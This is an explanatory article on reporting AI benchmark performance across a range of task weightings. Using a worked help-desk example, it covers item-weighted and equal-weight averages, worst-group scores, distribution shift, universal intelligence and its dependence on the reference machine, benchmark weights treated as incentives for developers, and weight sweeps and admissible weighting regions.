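# Reporting AI performance across a range of weightings instead of as one score

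## What a single score adds up, and the weights inside it

A benchmark is a set of test cases and a rule for scoring an AI system's answers. Evaluators usually run a system on every case and publish the average score, and most comparisons between systems use that one number. The average weights each topic by its number of cases. If 400 of a benchmark's 500 cases concern web software and 100 concern databases, web software counts four times as much as databases, whether or not the people who collected the cases intended that. Reporting performance across a range of weightings means showing how the score changes as those weights change, either beside the single score or in place of it.

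*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that aggregation has had much less attention than other weaknesses of benchmarks, such as contamination, where test questions leak into a system's training data. Yet the usual plain average treats every test item as equally valuable.

### Environments, weightings and averages

An environment is a setting, task type, domain or group of users in which an evaluator can measure performance separately. A weighting, or mix, is a list of non-negative shares, summing to one, that fixes how much each environment counts. Multiply each environment's score by its share, add the products, and the result is the weighted average score:

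weighted average score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here sᵢ is the score in environment i and wᵢ is its share.

The item-weighted average weights each environment by its share of the test cases, which gives the same result as averaging over all the cases at once. The equal-weight average gives each of k environments a weight of 1/k, however many cases it holds. These are the micro and macro averages of machine-learning textbooks. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example in which a classifier gets 80 of 100 cases right. Its micro recall is 80.0%, but its macro recall is 74.4%, because it recognises only half of one class.

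The worst-group score is the lowest score among the named groups, which the evaluator defined beforehand, such as regions, languages or age bands. It is also the lowest value that any weighting of those groups can produce, since an average cannot fall below its smallest term and reaches it only when all the weight is on the lowest-scoring group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, rely on this equivalence when they treat protecting the worst group as the same problem as protecting against the worst possible mix of groups.

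Suppose a company has to choose between two models for its help desk. Billing questions (A) make up 70% of the test cases, technical faults (B) 20% and fraud reports (C) 10%.

| | Share of test cases | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 70% | 95 | 88 |
| Environment B | 20% | 80 | 86 |
| Environment C | 10% | 50 | 80 |
| Item-weighted average | | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| Equal-weight average | | 75.0 | 84.7 |
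| Worst-group score | | 50 | 80 |

Model 1 wins on the item-weighted average and loses on both other rules. Its 7-point lead in A, at a weight of 0.7, adds 4.9 points. Its deficits of 6 points in B and 30 in C subtract only 1.2 and 3.0, which leaves it 0.7 points ahead. With equal weights, the same three differences leave it 9.7 points behind.

The gap can be wider than this. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a class in which a large subgroup, with 90% of the members, has a recall of 0.95 and a small one has a recall of 0.10. The recall for the class is 0.865 if the subgroups are weighted by frequency and 0.525 if they are weighted equally.

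This assumes that the evaluator scores each environment before averaging. Averaging first can remove all information about the error in each environment. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups of people. In the first, 80% prefer option A and the model predicts 20%; in the second, 20% prefer it and the model predicts 80%. Across both groups combined, the actual and predicted shares are both 50%, so the pooled error is zero. The error within each group is 0.6, so any weighted average of the group errors is also 0.6.

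### Where the weights come from

In many benchmarks, the weights follow from how many cases the designers collected, and nobody chooses them directly. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a test of writing for online shops, gives every query equal weight, so, as the paper states, each task contributes in proportion to its number of queries. The full test in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) has 80 coding, 50 office, 60 security and 70 web tasks, so coding carries 31% of the score and office work 19%. Its 40-task pilot set has ten tasks from each domain, so weighting every task equally gives the same average as weighting every domain equally, and the pilot score weights the four domains differently from the full score.

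The imbalance is often much larger. MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, has 1,534 questions on professional law and 100 on US foreign policy, according to the documentation of the evaluation toolkit EvalScope. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs from twelve projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) found that one project, the web framework Django, supplies nearly half the bugs and the five largest supply over 80%. The five smallest supply about 8% in total, so a system could fail on all five and lose only about 8 points. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a different test, SWE-bench Pro, but because of contamination, which is a separate defect from the skewed weights.

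Other designers set the weights by hand. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on production work, gives six domains equal weight, regardless of how many tasks each contains. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of language models built from four categories weighted at 25% each. A set of 91 long office tasks and a set of 3,000 questions on knowledge and hallucination each carry 15% of the index. If every item had counted equally, the questions would have carried 33 times as much weight as the tasks. The total hides differences between a model's category scores. In a snapshot of the index taken by Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general tasks, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

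The result of equal weighting depends on how the designer divides the tasks into categories, so it isn't neutral. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, acknowledges that splitting a benchmark arbitrarily in two would in effect double its weight. The same applies to the help desk. If the evaluator divides billing questions into seven topics and technical faults into two, each with the same score as before, and leaves fraud whole, the equal-weight averages across the ten resulting environments are 87.5 and 86.8. This puts Model 1 back in front, although only the list of categories has changed.

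Weights can also arise from the averaging formula. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which coding agents try to make programs run faster, uses a harmonic mean, which gives very low results more weight. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that each submission's ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the quantity that determines its score. Penalising near-total failures may well be sensible, but a reader who sees "498 tasks" is unlikely to guess that ten of them determine most of the result, or that the ten differ from agent to agent.

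The rule doesn't always matter. *GENEB* (2026) scores 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, and its item-weighted and category-weighted rankings are nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.988. Most reasonable weightings give nearly the same order when systems are strong and weak in the same areas or differ a lot in overall quality. An evaluator has to compute more than one weighting to find out whether the choice affects the ranking.

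### Three unknowns behind one number

People who disagree about the help desk's two models may disagree about which queries the company will receive, how accurate the scores are, or how bad it is to mishandle a fraud report. A single average does not separate these three questions.

The mix of tasks a system will meet depends on its future users, and a benchmark's contents are weak evidence of that mix. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) maps 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks, onto US occupations. The tasks cluster heavily in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. The paper estimates that management work is 88% digital and legal work 70%, but management gets 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%. It attributes this largely to methodological convenience, because designers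 favour work that is easy to specify and check. Employment shares don't predict a particular system's usage either, but they show how far a benchmark's task counts can differ from the work people do. One response is to publish different mixes for different users. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* combines largely the same tests into separate indexes by profession, weighting them by how often each capability comes up in that field. A test of completing workflows across business software gets 35% of the weight in the index for strategy and operations and 5% in the one for law.

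Performance within each environment is a matter of measurement. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test questions are only a sample of that population. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The uncertainty is greatest in environments with few test cases. If the help desk's test has 1,000 cases, each marked right or wrong, Model 1's score of 95 in A is based on 700 cases and has a 95% margin of error of about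 1.6 points. Its score of 50 in C is based on 100 cases and has a margin of nearly 10 points.

How much each environment should matter is a value judgement that testing and traffic data can't settle. A mishandled fraud report may harm a customer far more than a mishandled billing question. Model 1's item-weighted lead is small enough that Model 2 overtakes it once the company counts a case in C as worth about 1.23 cases in A or B, with the mix of queries and all six scores unchanged. Someone must also decide whose judgement of importance to use. Haupt and colleagues used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to do or assist with, and they say that this leaves out consumers, firms and students, among others.

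There is a further complication if developers train towards the published score. In the simplest version of Haupt and colleagues' model, an item with social value w should get the published weight

v = w · x / (x + r·s)

where x measures how cheaply developers can improve on the item, s is the noise in its results and r is the developers' aversion to risk. When x equals r·s, the best published weight is half the item's social value. A benchmark meant to steer investment and one meant to inform a buyer could thus rightly use different weights, even if their designers agreed completely about what matters.

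### A changed mix and changed performance

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a system and the cases it is later used on. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The drop alone does not show its cause. Maryland may have more of the people whose employment the model already found hard to predict. People with the same recorded characteristics may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland than in West Virginia. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data.

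If only the shares of familiar cases have changed, reweighting can represent the shift exactly. Yang and colleagues formalise this situation as a fixed set of groups whose shares change. If the help desk's queries move to 40% A, 30% B and 30% C, Model 1's average becomes 77.0 and Model 2's becomes 85.0, with no need for another test. Epidemiologists make the same correction when they compare populations of different ages. Australian surveys from 2004–05 put long-term circulatory disease at 12% among Indigenous Australians and 18% in the whole population, even though the Indigenous rate was higher in every age band above 24. The overall Indigenous rate was lower because the Indigenous population was younger.

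Reweighting assumes that the score within each environment has not changed. Suppose the company also launches a new product, and Model 1's score on technical faults falls from 80 to 70. Its true average under the new mix is 74.0, but an evaluator who only reweights the old scores still reports 77.0. To detect the drop, the evaluator has to test the model again on current cases from B.

With fresh scores in hand, the evaluator can divide the total change into two parts by a method that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa devised in 1955 and economists later adopted. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) gives the modern formula. Adapted to environments, it is:

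change = Σ (new share − old share) × old score + Σ new share × (new score − old score)

Model 1's score fell from 87.5 to 74.0. The changed mix accounts for 10.5 points of the drop, and the lower performance in B accounts for 3.0. This split depends partly on convention. If we calculate the effect of the mix using the new scores, and the effect of performance using the old shares, the figures are 11.5 and 2.0 instead.

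A new environment is harder to handle because there is no old score to reweight. Cai and colleagues compare performance before and after a shift only on the kinds of cases that are reasonably common in both populations, with a separate term for cases that were rare or missing in training. Suppose 10% of the help desk's queries now concern an untested subject, D, and the other 90% keep their original mix. Model 1's true average could be anywhere from about 79 to 89, depending on its score in D. Model 2's range is almost the same, so the two models' scores in D could determine which is better.

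Whether a change in score reflects a changed mix or changed performance also depends on how the evaluator divides the cases. In Maxson and colleagues' example, if the small subgroup grows from 10% to 30% of its class, recall for the class falls from 0.865 to 0.695. An evaluator who treats the class as one environment will conclude that the classifier has got worse there, but one who measures the subgroups separately will find that its performance on each is unchanged and only the mix is different.

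Evaluators who do not want to commit themselves to one set of weights can publish:

- averages and rankings recomputed over many different mixes of tasks
- the score of every named group, along with the worst-group score
- a worst-subpopulation curve, which plots the worst average over all parts of the tested population of at least a given size, named or not
- quantile risk, the loss that a system stays at or below in a stated share of environments, such as 90%
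- power means, a family of averages that runs from the ordinary mean down to the minimum

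## Arguments for and against settling on one weighting

The argument for publishing a range is that people use the same AI system for different mixes of tasks, that the best system depends on the mix, and that no weighting of the tasks is neutral between users. On this view, a single score therefore rests on a choice that can change the result, and readers need to see that choice.

Differences between users' mixes matter only if performance also varies across environments, since a system that scored 85 in every environment would average 85 under any weighting. Gans (2026) argues in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that generative AI is very uneven, even across tasks that look alike. He cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. In his account, a user needs to know how reliable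 the system is on the task at hand.

The premise that rankings depend on the mix is less certain. It holds at the help desk, but it fails when one system dominates another, meaning that the first scores at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, because then no weighting can reverse the order. Even without dominance, the order may barely change, as in GENEB.

The claim that no weighting is neutral is harder to test, because it rules out every candidate. The two candidates with serious arguments for them are weighting environments by their simplicity and weighting them equally.

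### Weighting every possible environment by its simplicity

The most ambitious single score is universal intelligence, a measure that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in the 2000s. It covers every computable environment, meaning any setting that a computer program could simulate by taking in an agent's actions and returning observations and rewards. An agent's universal intelligence is

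Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justified the preference for simple ones by Occam's razor.

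The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, the language is a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes the complexity of every environment by at most a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run a translator for the other. A few extra bits make little difference when measuring the complexity of very long strings. But in universal intelligence, complexity is an exponent in each environment's weight, so a difference of 10 bits can change the weight by a factor of 1,024.

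Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009) shows that the choice of machine can make an arbitrary environment dominate the measure. Hibbard designed a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment. Any program that starts with between 1 and n zeros followed by a 1 never finishes, and ordinary programs run only after a prefix of n + 1 zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have at most 2^(−n). If the chosen environment is a game of chess and n is 10, an agent's universal intelligence is half its chess score plus less than a thousandth, so the measure is in effect a chess test.

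*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) extended the problem to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI has the highest possible universal intelligence if the same reference machine defines both the agent and the measure, but it can score close to the minimum if the measure uses a different machine. In their example environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. If that environment carries 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while the best agent scores at least 0.999.

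The same method can also raise an agent's score. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. That machine gives most of the weight to an environment that cuts off all reward to any agent that departs from the chosen agent's behaviour.

These machines are contrived, and an evaluator could reasonably refuse to use them, but would then have to choose a replacement. Hibbard suggested starting from an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since we describe the physical world largely with numbers. Leike and Hutter considered allowing only machines that need short translators to and from a standard one, but noted that someone must still choose the standard. They also recount an attempt to average over all machines according to how easily the machines simulate one another, which failed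 because no stable average exists. These attempts don't prove that a neutral weighting is impossible, but they do show that we can't derive one from simplicity without first choosing a language.

Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents act differently at some point, one can build an environment that from then on gives full reward for the first agent's action and nothing for any other, so the second agent does worse there. With a long enough list of environments, some weighting will therefore reverse any ranking of two such agents. The existence of that weighting is no evidence about a real choice. A reversal matters when it occurs at a mix of environments that somebody might plausibly meet.

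### Equal weights as a neutral default

On a finite list of environments, or a bounded scale, equal weights are at least possible. The best argument for them is a theorem from October 2026 by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place each test question on a difficulty scale z from 0 to 1. Let Δ(z) be one model's lead over another at difficulty z, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and let ρ be the average lead when all parts of the scale count equally. The evaluator knows nothing about where on the scale the lead lies. For each weighting μ of the scale, the smallest lead that the evaluator might then observe is

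V(μ) = the lowest possible value of ∫ Δ(z) dμ(z), over every Δ whose uniform average is ρ

By the theorem, V(μ) never exceeds ρ, and only uniform weighting reaches ρ. In this sense, uniform weighting is the unique maximin choice, the one with the best worst case.

Suppose a model has a true average lead of 10 points, and a benchmark places 80% of its weight on the easier half of the scale. The model might be 80 points behind on the easier half and 100 points ahead on the harder half, which averages to 10. The benchmark would show it 44 points behind. Any unequal weighting can understate a lead in this way, because the lead may lie mostly where the weights are low. With uniform weights, the measured lead is 10 points wherever on the scale it lies.

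Sun and colleagues present uniform weighting as a default for evaluators who have no information about the difficulty that matters to them, and don't claim it is best in general. Even as a default it has a weakness, because what counts as "uniform" depends on the difficulty scale. If one model leads by 4 points on every question below 0.5 difficulty and trails by 3 on every question above it, uniform weights put it half a point ahead. Squaring all the difficulty values keeps the questions in the same order on a scale from 0 to 1, but the easier questions now occupy only the bottom quarter. Uniform weights on this new scale put the same model 1.25 points behind.

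Sun and colleagues take their scale from item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that an AI model of ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is 1/(1 + e^(b−θ)). This gives some reason to prefer b as the measure of difficulty, because each one-unit increase in b lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount. But measuring difficulty by e^b instead would change the spacing of the questions without changing any of the theory's predictions.

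The endpoints also matter, because the researchers rescale b so that the easiest question in a benchmark is at 0 and the hardest at 1. If b runs from −2 to 2, a question with b = 0 is at 0.5. Adding one question with b = 6 moves that question to 0.25.

A deeper problem is that the theorem's premises already measure ρ, the lead to be preserved, by a uniform average over the scale. If we define ρ by some other smooth weighting, the same theorem makes that weighting the unique maximin choice, which we can show by stretching the scale until the weighting becomes uniform. So the theorem is useful to an evaluator who already cares about the uniform average and doesn't know where models differ, but it gives no reason to care about that average.

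When the environments are named categories, splitting a category is equivalent to stretching the scale, and this was enough to put Model 1 back in front at the help desk. Gans gives an example of two competing equal weightings, in which a bridge alternates between 2-metre spans and dangerous 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres if every span counts equally. It is 6.8 metres if every metre counts equally, as it does for someone walking across, because the walker spends 80% of the journey on long spans. A user who tolerates an average of up to 6 metres would accept the bridge on the first figure and refuse it on the second.

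Making the list of environments complete does not help either. Hibbard considered every environment that has a given finite number of states and never returns to a previous one. If these environments all have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, because past rewards then carry no information about future ones. Equal weighting can rank systems only after somebody has decided which environments to leave out. It is a sensible convention where the list has its own justification, such as a law that gives each of a country's regions equal standing.

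### The objection that only the average mix matters

Suppose we accept that no weighting is neutral. It still doesn't follow that anyone needs a range. A weighted average score is linear in the weights, so a user who is unsure of the mix can average over the possible mixes first:

E[w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ] = E[w₁]s₁ + … + E[wₖ]sₖ

The left side is the expected score given the user's beliefs about the mix, and the right side is the score at the average mix. If the help desk's manager thinks a mix of 70% A, 20% B and 10% C is as likely as one of 40%, 30% and 30%, the average mix is 55%, 25% and 20%. Model 1 scores 82.25 there and Model 2 scores 85.9, which equal the averages of each model's scores under the two separate mixes. A manager who cares about the expected score should choose Model 2 and can ignore the range.

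Uncertainty about the scores doesn't weaken this objection as long as the scores don't vary with the mix, because the manager can use expected scores. If fraud reports also get harder in the months when they are more common, the manager has to allow for that correlation. Differences in importance don't weaken the objection either, because the manager can multiply each environment's share by the value of a correct answer there.

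The argument even applies to universal intelligence. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that any measure of intelligence based on average performance across environments is, under weak technical conditions and up to a constant factor, the same as performance in one environment. That environment behaves as if it had drawn one of the original environments at the start, with probabilities equal to their weights, and then stayed with it. So even a weighting of infinitely many environments describes a single situation, in which an agent is about to be placed in one of them at random.

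One reply is that a published score has many readers whose average mixes differ. Suppose the two mixes above belong to two companies. Model 1 leads by 0.7 points on the first company's queries, and Model 2 leads by 8 points on the second's, so the companies should choose different models. If both relied on a score at the average of their mixes, the first would choose the wrong model. This is a decisive argument against publishing only one number. However, each company still needs only one number per model and can calculate it from the three environment scores. The reply justifies publishing those scores, or results for several typical mixes, but it doesn't show that any individual user needs a range.

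The objection also assumes that the user must choose one system for everything. A company that can sort its queries could send billing questions to Model 1 and the rest to Model 2, and score 91.7 on the original mix, well above either model alone. Gans analyses a similar choice, between using an AI system and doing without it. In his model a user's gain from using the system on a task is 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is larger when errors matter less, and the gain from doing without it is zero. A user who can't tell where errors are likely should adopt the system only if the average gain is positive. A user who can see the expected error on each task uses the system only where it helps, and so can benefit even if the average gain is negative. This reply works for users who can recognise which environment a task belongs to, but Gans shows that learning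 this from experience can be slow. Like the argument from many users, it supports reporting separate environment scores more than reporting a set of weighted averages.

Thresholds and risk aversion are a more direct challenge to the objection, because they make the value of a score non-linear. If the help desk loses a contract whenever its score falls below 80, Model 1's 82.25 at the average mix looks safe, but it would score 77.0 under one of the two mixes that the manager considers equally likely. Reporting only the average mix would leave out this risk. How much this matters depends on how long a mix lasts. If the mix changes from day to day and the contract depends on the yearly average, good days offset bad ones and the average mix is again a fair guide. A manager with definite beliefs and a clear idea of how bad each result would be also needs results only for the mixes that those beliefs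 allow, not for every conceivable weighting.

A public service may owe every language group an adequate standard, however few of its users speak a given language. Estimates of the mix are irrelevant to whether it has met that duty. Giving a small group more weight doesn't fully express the duty either, because unless that group carries all the weight, a large enough gain elsewhere can offset its loss in the average. Where such a duty exists, the reply succeeds completely. But the duty requires a score for each protected group and a minimum for it to meet, and a sweep over task mixes is a roundabout way to provide them.

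The best reply in favor of a range is that many users have no definite beliefs to average. A company launching a new service may know only that its mix will lie somewhere between the two above. Some would answer that the company must act anyway, so it should settle on its best guess. But a guess made only for want of anything better has the same problems as equal weights, and the range can sometimes show which model to choose without one. Here, Model 2 leads for every mix more than about 8% of the way from the first to the second, so the company can choose it unless it has reason to expect a mix very close to the first.

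If the models' ranking changes in the middle of the plausible range of weightings, the company needs a further rule to choose between them, such as preferring the model with the better worst case. Someone also has to choose the range. If it includes every possible weighting, each model's average runs from its lowest environment score to its highest, which is 50 to 95 for Model 1 and 80 to 88 for Model 2. A narrower range is more informative, but people can dispute its limits as easily as they can dispute a single set of weights.

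### Published weights as a contract with developers

The discussion so far has treated scores as fixed, but developers train towards published scores, so the weights also affect which systems get built. In May 2026 Haupt and colleagues modelled a published weighting as a contract between a benchmark's designer and a developer. They adapted a 1991 theory by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about how to reward someone whose job has several parts. The earlier formula for a single test item is the simplest case of the full model, which allows for many items, some of which improve together.

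The developer divides its effort, a, among activities such as pretraining, fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning. The item scores are y = Aa + ε, where the matrix A converts effort into expected scores and ε is noise with covariance matrix Σ. Effort costs ½aᵀCa, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The designer publishes the weighted score vᵀy. The developer weighs its expected score against the cost of effort and the risk from noise, and its best response is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The expected item scores are then Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ.

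If w is the value of each item to society, the designer wants to maximise

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

These terms are the social value of the improvements, the cost of the effort and the cost of the risk. The maximum is at

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

The terms in this formula work as follows:

- w is a value judgement about how much an improvement on each item is worth.
- M describes improvability. Its diagonal entries are large for items that are cheap to improve, and its other entries are large for pairs of items that the same activities improve.
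- Σ describes the noise in the item scores, including the luck of individual training runs.
- r is the developer's aversion to risk.
- Mw is the social value that the designer gains by adding a little weight to each item, and multiplying by (M + rΣ)⁻¹ adjusts for the effort and risk that this imposes.

If the developer doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the best weights are simply w (provided M is invertible). Otherwise they can differ a lot from w. For example, a benchmark might have two items, handling fraud reports, with a social value of 1, and a quiz about common scams, with a value of 0. If M has 2s on the diagonal and 1s elsewhere, r is 1, and both items have independent noise with a variance of 1, the best weights are 0.625 for fraud reports and 0.125 for the quiz. The quiz gets some weight because the effort that improves it also improves fraud handling, and because a second measurement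 spreads the developer's risk. If the noise variance in the fraud test triples, the weights become 0.357 and 0.214 even though the social values haven't changed, so a reader who took the weights as a measure of what matters would be badly misled.

Haupt and colleagues used small models to estimate rough proxies for the inputs to v* on a collection of older tests, but didn't calculate v* itself for a real benchmark. Fine-tuning on examples was the cheapest way to improve about half of the items, reinforcement learning for 35% and pretraining for 14%. They conclude that a plain average would probably steer developers towards items that fine-tuning improves cheaply. They acknowledge that their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far these figures apply to leading models.

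The market also affects the direction of the correction for noise. If two developers compete for first place on a leaderboard, a different constant replaces r. This constant can be negative when the prize for winning is large compared with the noise, and if it is, the best weighting favours noisy items over precise ones.

The model gives mixed support for publishing a range. Its solution is a single weighting to which the designer commits. Since v* is linear in w, a designer torn between two views of social value does best to average the two resulting sets of weights, so the argument about the average mix applies here too. However, v* isn't linear in r, and r is hard to measure. Haupt and colleagues suggest committing to a value of r and a view of social welfare, then publishing one v* as the headline weighting, with a range beside it showing how v* changes with those assumptions.

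The effects of publishing a range without a headline score depend on how buyers use it. If each buyer applies their own weighting, and the developer benefits from all of them in proportion, the developer does best by responding as it would to their average weighting, so the range does no harm. But developers may choose which weighting to advertise, a problem that Haupt and colleagues leave unresolved.

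A small extension of their model has two environments of equal social value and no noise, and improvement in each costs half the square of the effort. The published range lets either environment's share be anything from 20% to 80%. A developer that can quote its best figure does better to specialise, putting an effort of 0.8 into one environment and 0.2 into the other. If buyers look at its worst figure, it puts 0.5 into each. Social value minus cost is 0.16 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so a designer who publishes a range has reason to specify which figure developers may quote. This comparison assumes that one system serves everybody. Specialisation may serve users better if several developers focus on different environments and users can send each task to the right system.

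## How scores and rankings change as the mix of tasks changes

The most direct way to report a range is a weight sweep. The evaluator scores each environment once, chooses a set of mixes, and recomputes the weighted average for each mix.

At the help desk, the mix matters most for fraud reports (C), where Model 1 is 30 points behind. Suppose technical faults (B) stay at 20% of queries and fraud's share, c, grows at the expense of billing questions (A), which then make up 0.8 − c. The two averages are

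Model 1: 95(0.8 − c) + 80(0.2) + 50c = 92 − 45c

Model 2: 88(0.8 − c) + 86(0.2) + 80c = 87.6 − 8c

Model 1's lead is the difference, 4.4 − 37c. It reaches zero when c is 4.4/37, or 11.9%.

| Share of C | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.0 | 87.6 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 89.8 | 87.2 | 2.6 |
| 10% (test mix) | 87.5 | 86.8 | 0.7 |
| 11.9% | 86.6 | 86.6 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 83.0 | 86.0 | −3.0 |
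| 30% | 78.5 | 85.2 | −6.7 |

A small change from the test mix is enough to change the ranking. If fraud reports replace billing questions in 19 of every 1,000 queries, the models tie, and any larger shift toward fraud reports puts Model 2 ahead.

A sweep also has to specify which environment's weight falls as another's rises. If fraud reports take the place of technical faults instead of billing questions, the crossing point moves to 12.9%. This change is small, but the choice can also reverse the direction of the effect. Model 1's lead shrinks as technical faults replace billing questions and grows as they replace fraud reports. A chart labelled only "share of technical faults" would therefore be ambiguous.

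When two tests rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, some weighting of the tests must give the systems equal averages. Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, prove that no single fixed-weight average can preserve both orders, so a combined ranking is meaningful only once someone has declared the weights. Their example compares two routers, Aurelio and LiteLLM, which are programs that choose which AI model should handle a task. On a question-answering benchmark, Aurelio succeeded on 68.3% of tasks and LiteLLM on 30.0%. On a test of calling software functions, LiteLLM was ahead by 83.3% to 81.1%.

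Where the crossing point falls determines whether such a reversal matters in practice. Here LiteLLM comes out ahead only if the function-calling test carries more than about 95% of the weight. Its lead on that test is also too small to distinguish from chance, as Kumar and Saminathan acknowledge. Almost any user could ignore this reversal, but the help desk could not ignore its own, because its crossing point is two percentage points from its test mix.

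### From one crossing point to regions of weightings

The possible mixes of three environments form a triangle. Each corner is a mix that contains only one environment. If b and c are the shares of B and C, the help desk's two models tie wherever 13b + 37c = 7. These ties form a straight line across the triangle, from a mix of 46% A and 54% B to one of 81% A and 19% C. Model 1 leads on the side that contains the all-A corner, and Model 2 leads on the other side.

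With more environments, the line becomes a flat surface in more dimensions. The region of mixes where a model leads always has flat sides and no holes, because a model that leads at two mixes also leads at every mix between them. To find out whether a model leads throughout a flat-sided range of mixes, an evaluator only has to check the corners.

If one model dominates the other, no tie line passes through the inside of the triangle. The dominant model never trails, and it ties only at a mix that gives no weight to any environment where it is better. With three or more models, a model may never lead even if no single rival dominates it. Suppose a third model scores 90, 82 and 60 on the help desk's three environments. It beats Model 1 in B and C, and Model 2 in A. But the other two models' scores average 91.5, 83 and 65, which is higher in every environment. So whatever the weighting, at least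 one of those two models beats the third.

Few users would consider every point in the triangle. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) start with only the admissible weightings, which are those that the stated requirements allow. They study rubrics for grading AI answers, so their weights apply to criteria instead of environments, but the arithmetic is the same. In one example, answer A names two ways to travel to a campus and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends a single option and is short. If the two criteria that A meets have weights of 0.35 each and the two that B meets have weights of 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner.

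Their rule is to calculate one model's smallest and largest lead over the other across the admissible set, and to name a winner only if both have the same sign. For the help desk, suppose the manager is sure only that B's share will be between 15% and 25% and C's between 5% and 15%. Model 1's lead could be anywhere from −1.8 to 3.2 points, so the manager can't name a winner under the rule. If C's share will be between 15% and 25% instead, Model 2 leads by between 0.5 and 5.5 points, so the manager can choose it without settling on an exact mix.

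Narrowing the admissible set can settle an open comparison but can't reverse a settled one. The newly settled results may be less reliable, however. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people scored AI responses on several criteria and also gave an overall judgement. Adding partial assumptions about trade-offs raised the share of comparisons that could be settled by 2.5 percentage points over dominance alone. The winner contradicted the person's overall judgement in 3.9% of the newly settled comparisons, about four times the 0.9% rate among those settled by dominance.

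Using an AI judge doesn't solve the problem of ranking mixed scores. Pan and colleagues gave six language models the criterion results for 1,345 pairs with conflicting strengths and told them to leave such pairs undecided. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models still named winners for between 9% and 81% of the pairs. In a related test, models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. These models could follow the rule, but reasoning can't determine how to weigh the criteria against each other when the rubric doesn't specify it.

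### The share of weightings a model wins

An evaluator can also summarise the triangle by drawing many weightings at random and reporting the share under which each model leads. The result, such as "Model 1 leads under 10% of weightings", is simple, but it depends on how the evaluator draws the weightings.

If every point in the triangle is equally likely, Model 1 leads under 10.2% of weightings, because its region is a smaller triangle with 7/13 × 7/37 of the total area. A common shortcut is to draw three random numbers between 0 and 1 and divide each by their sum. This produces more mixes near the centre of the triangle and fewer near its corners, although it looks just as neutral. It lowers Model 1's share to 4.5%.

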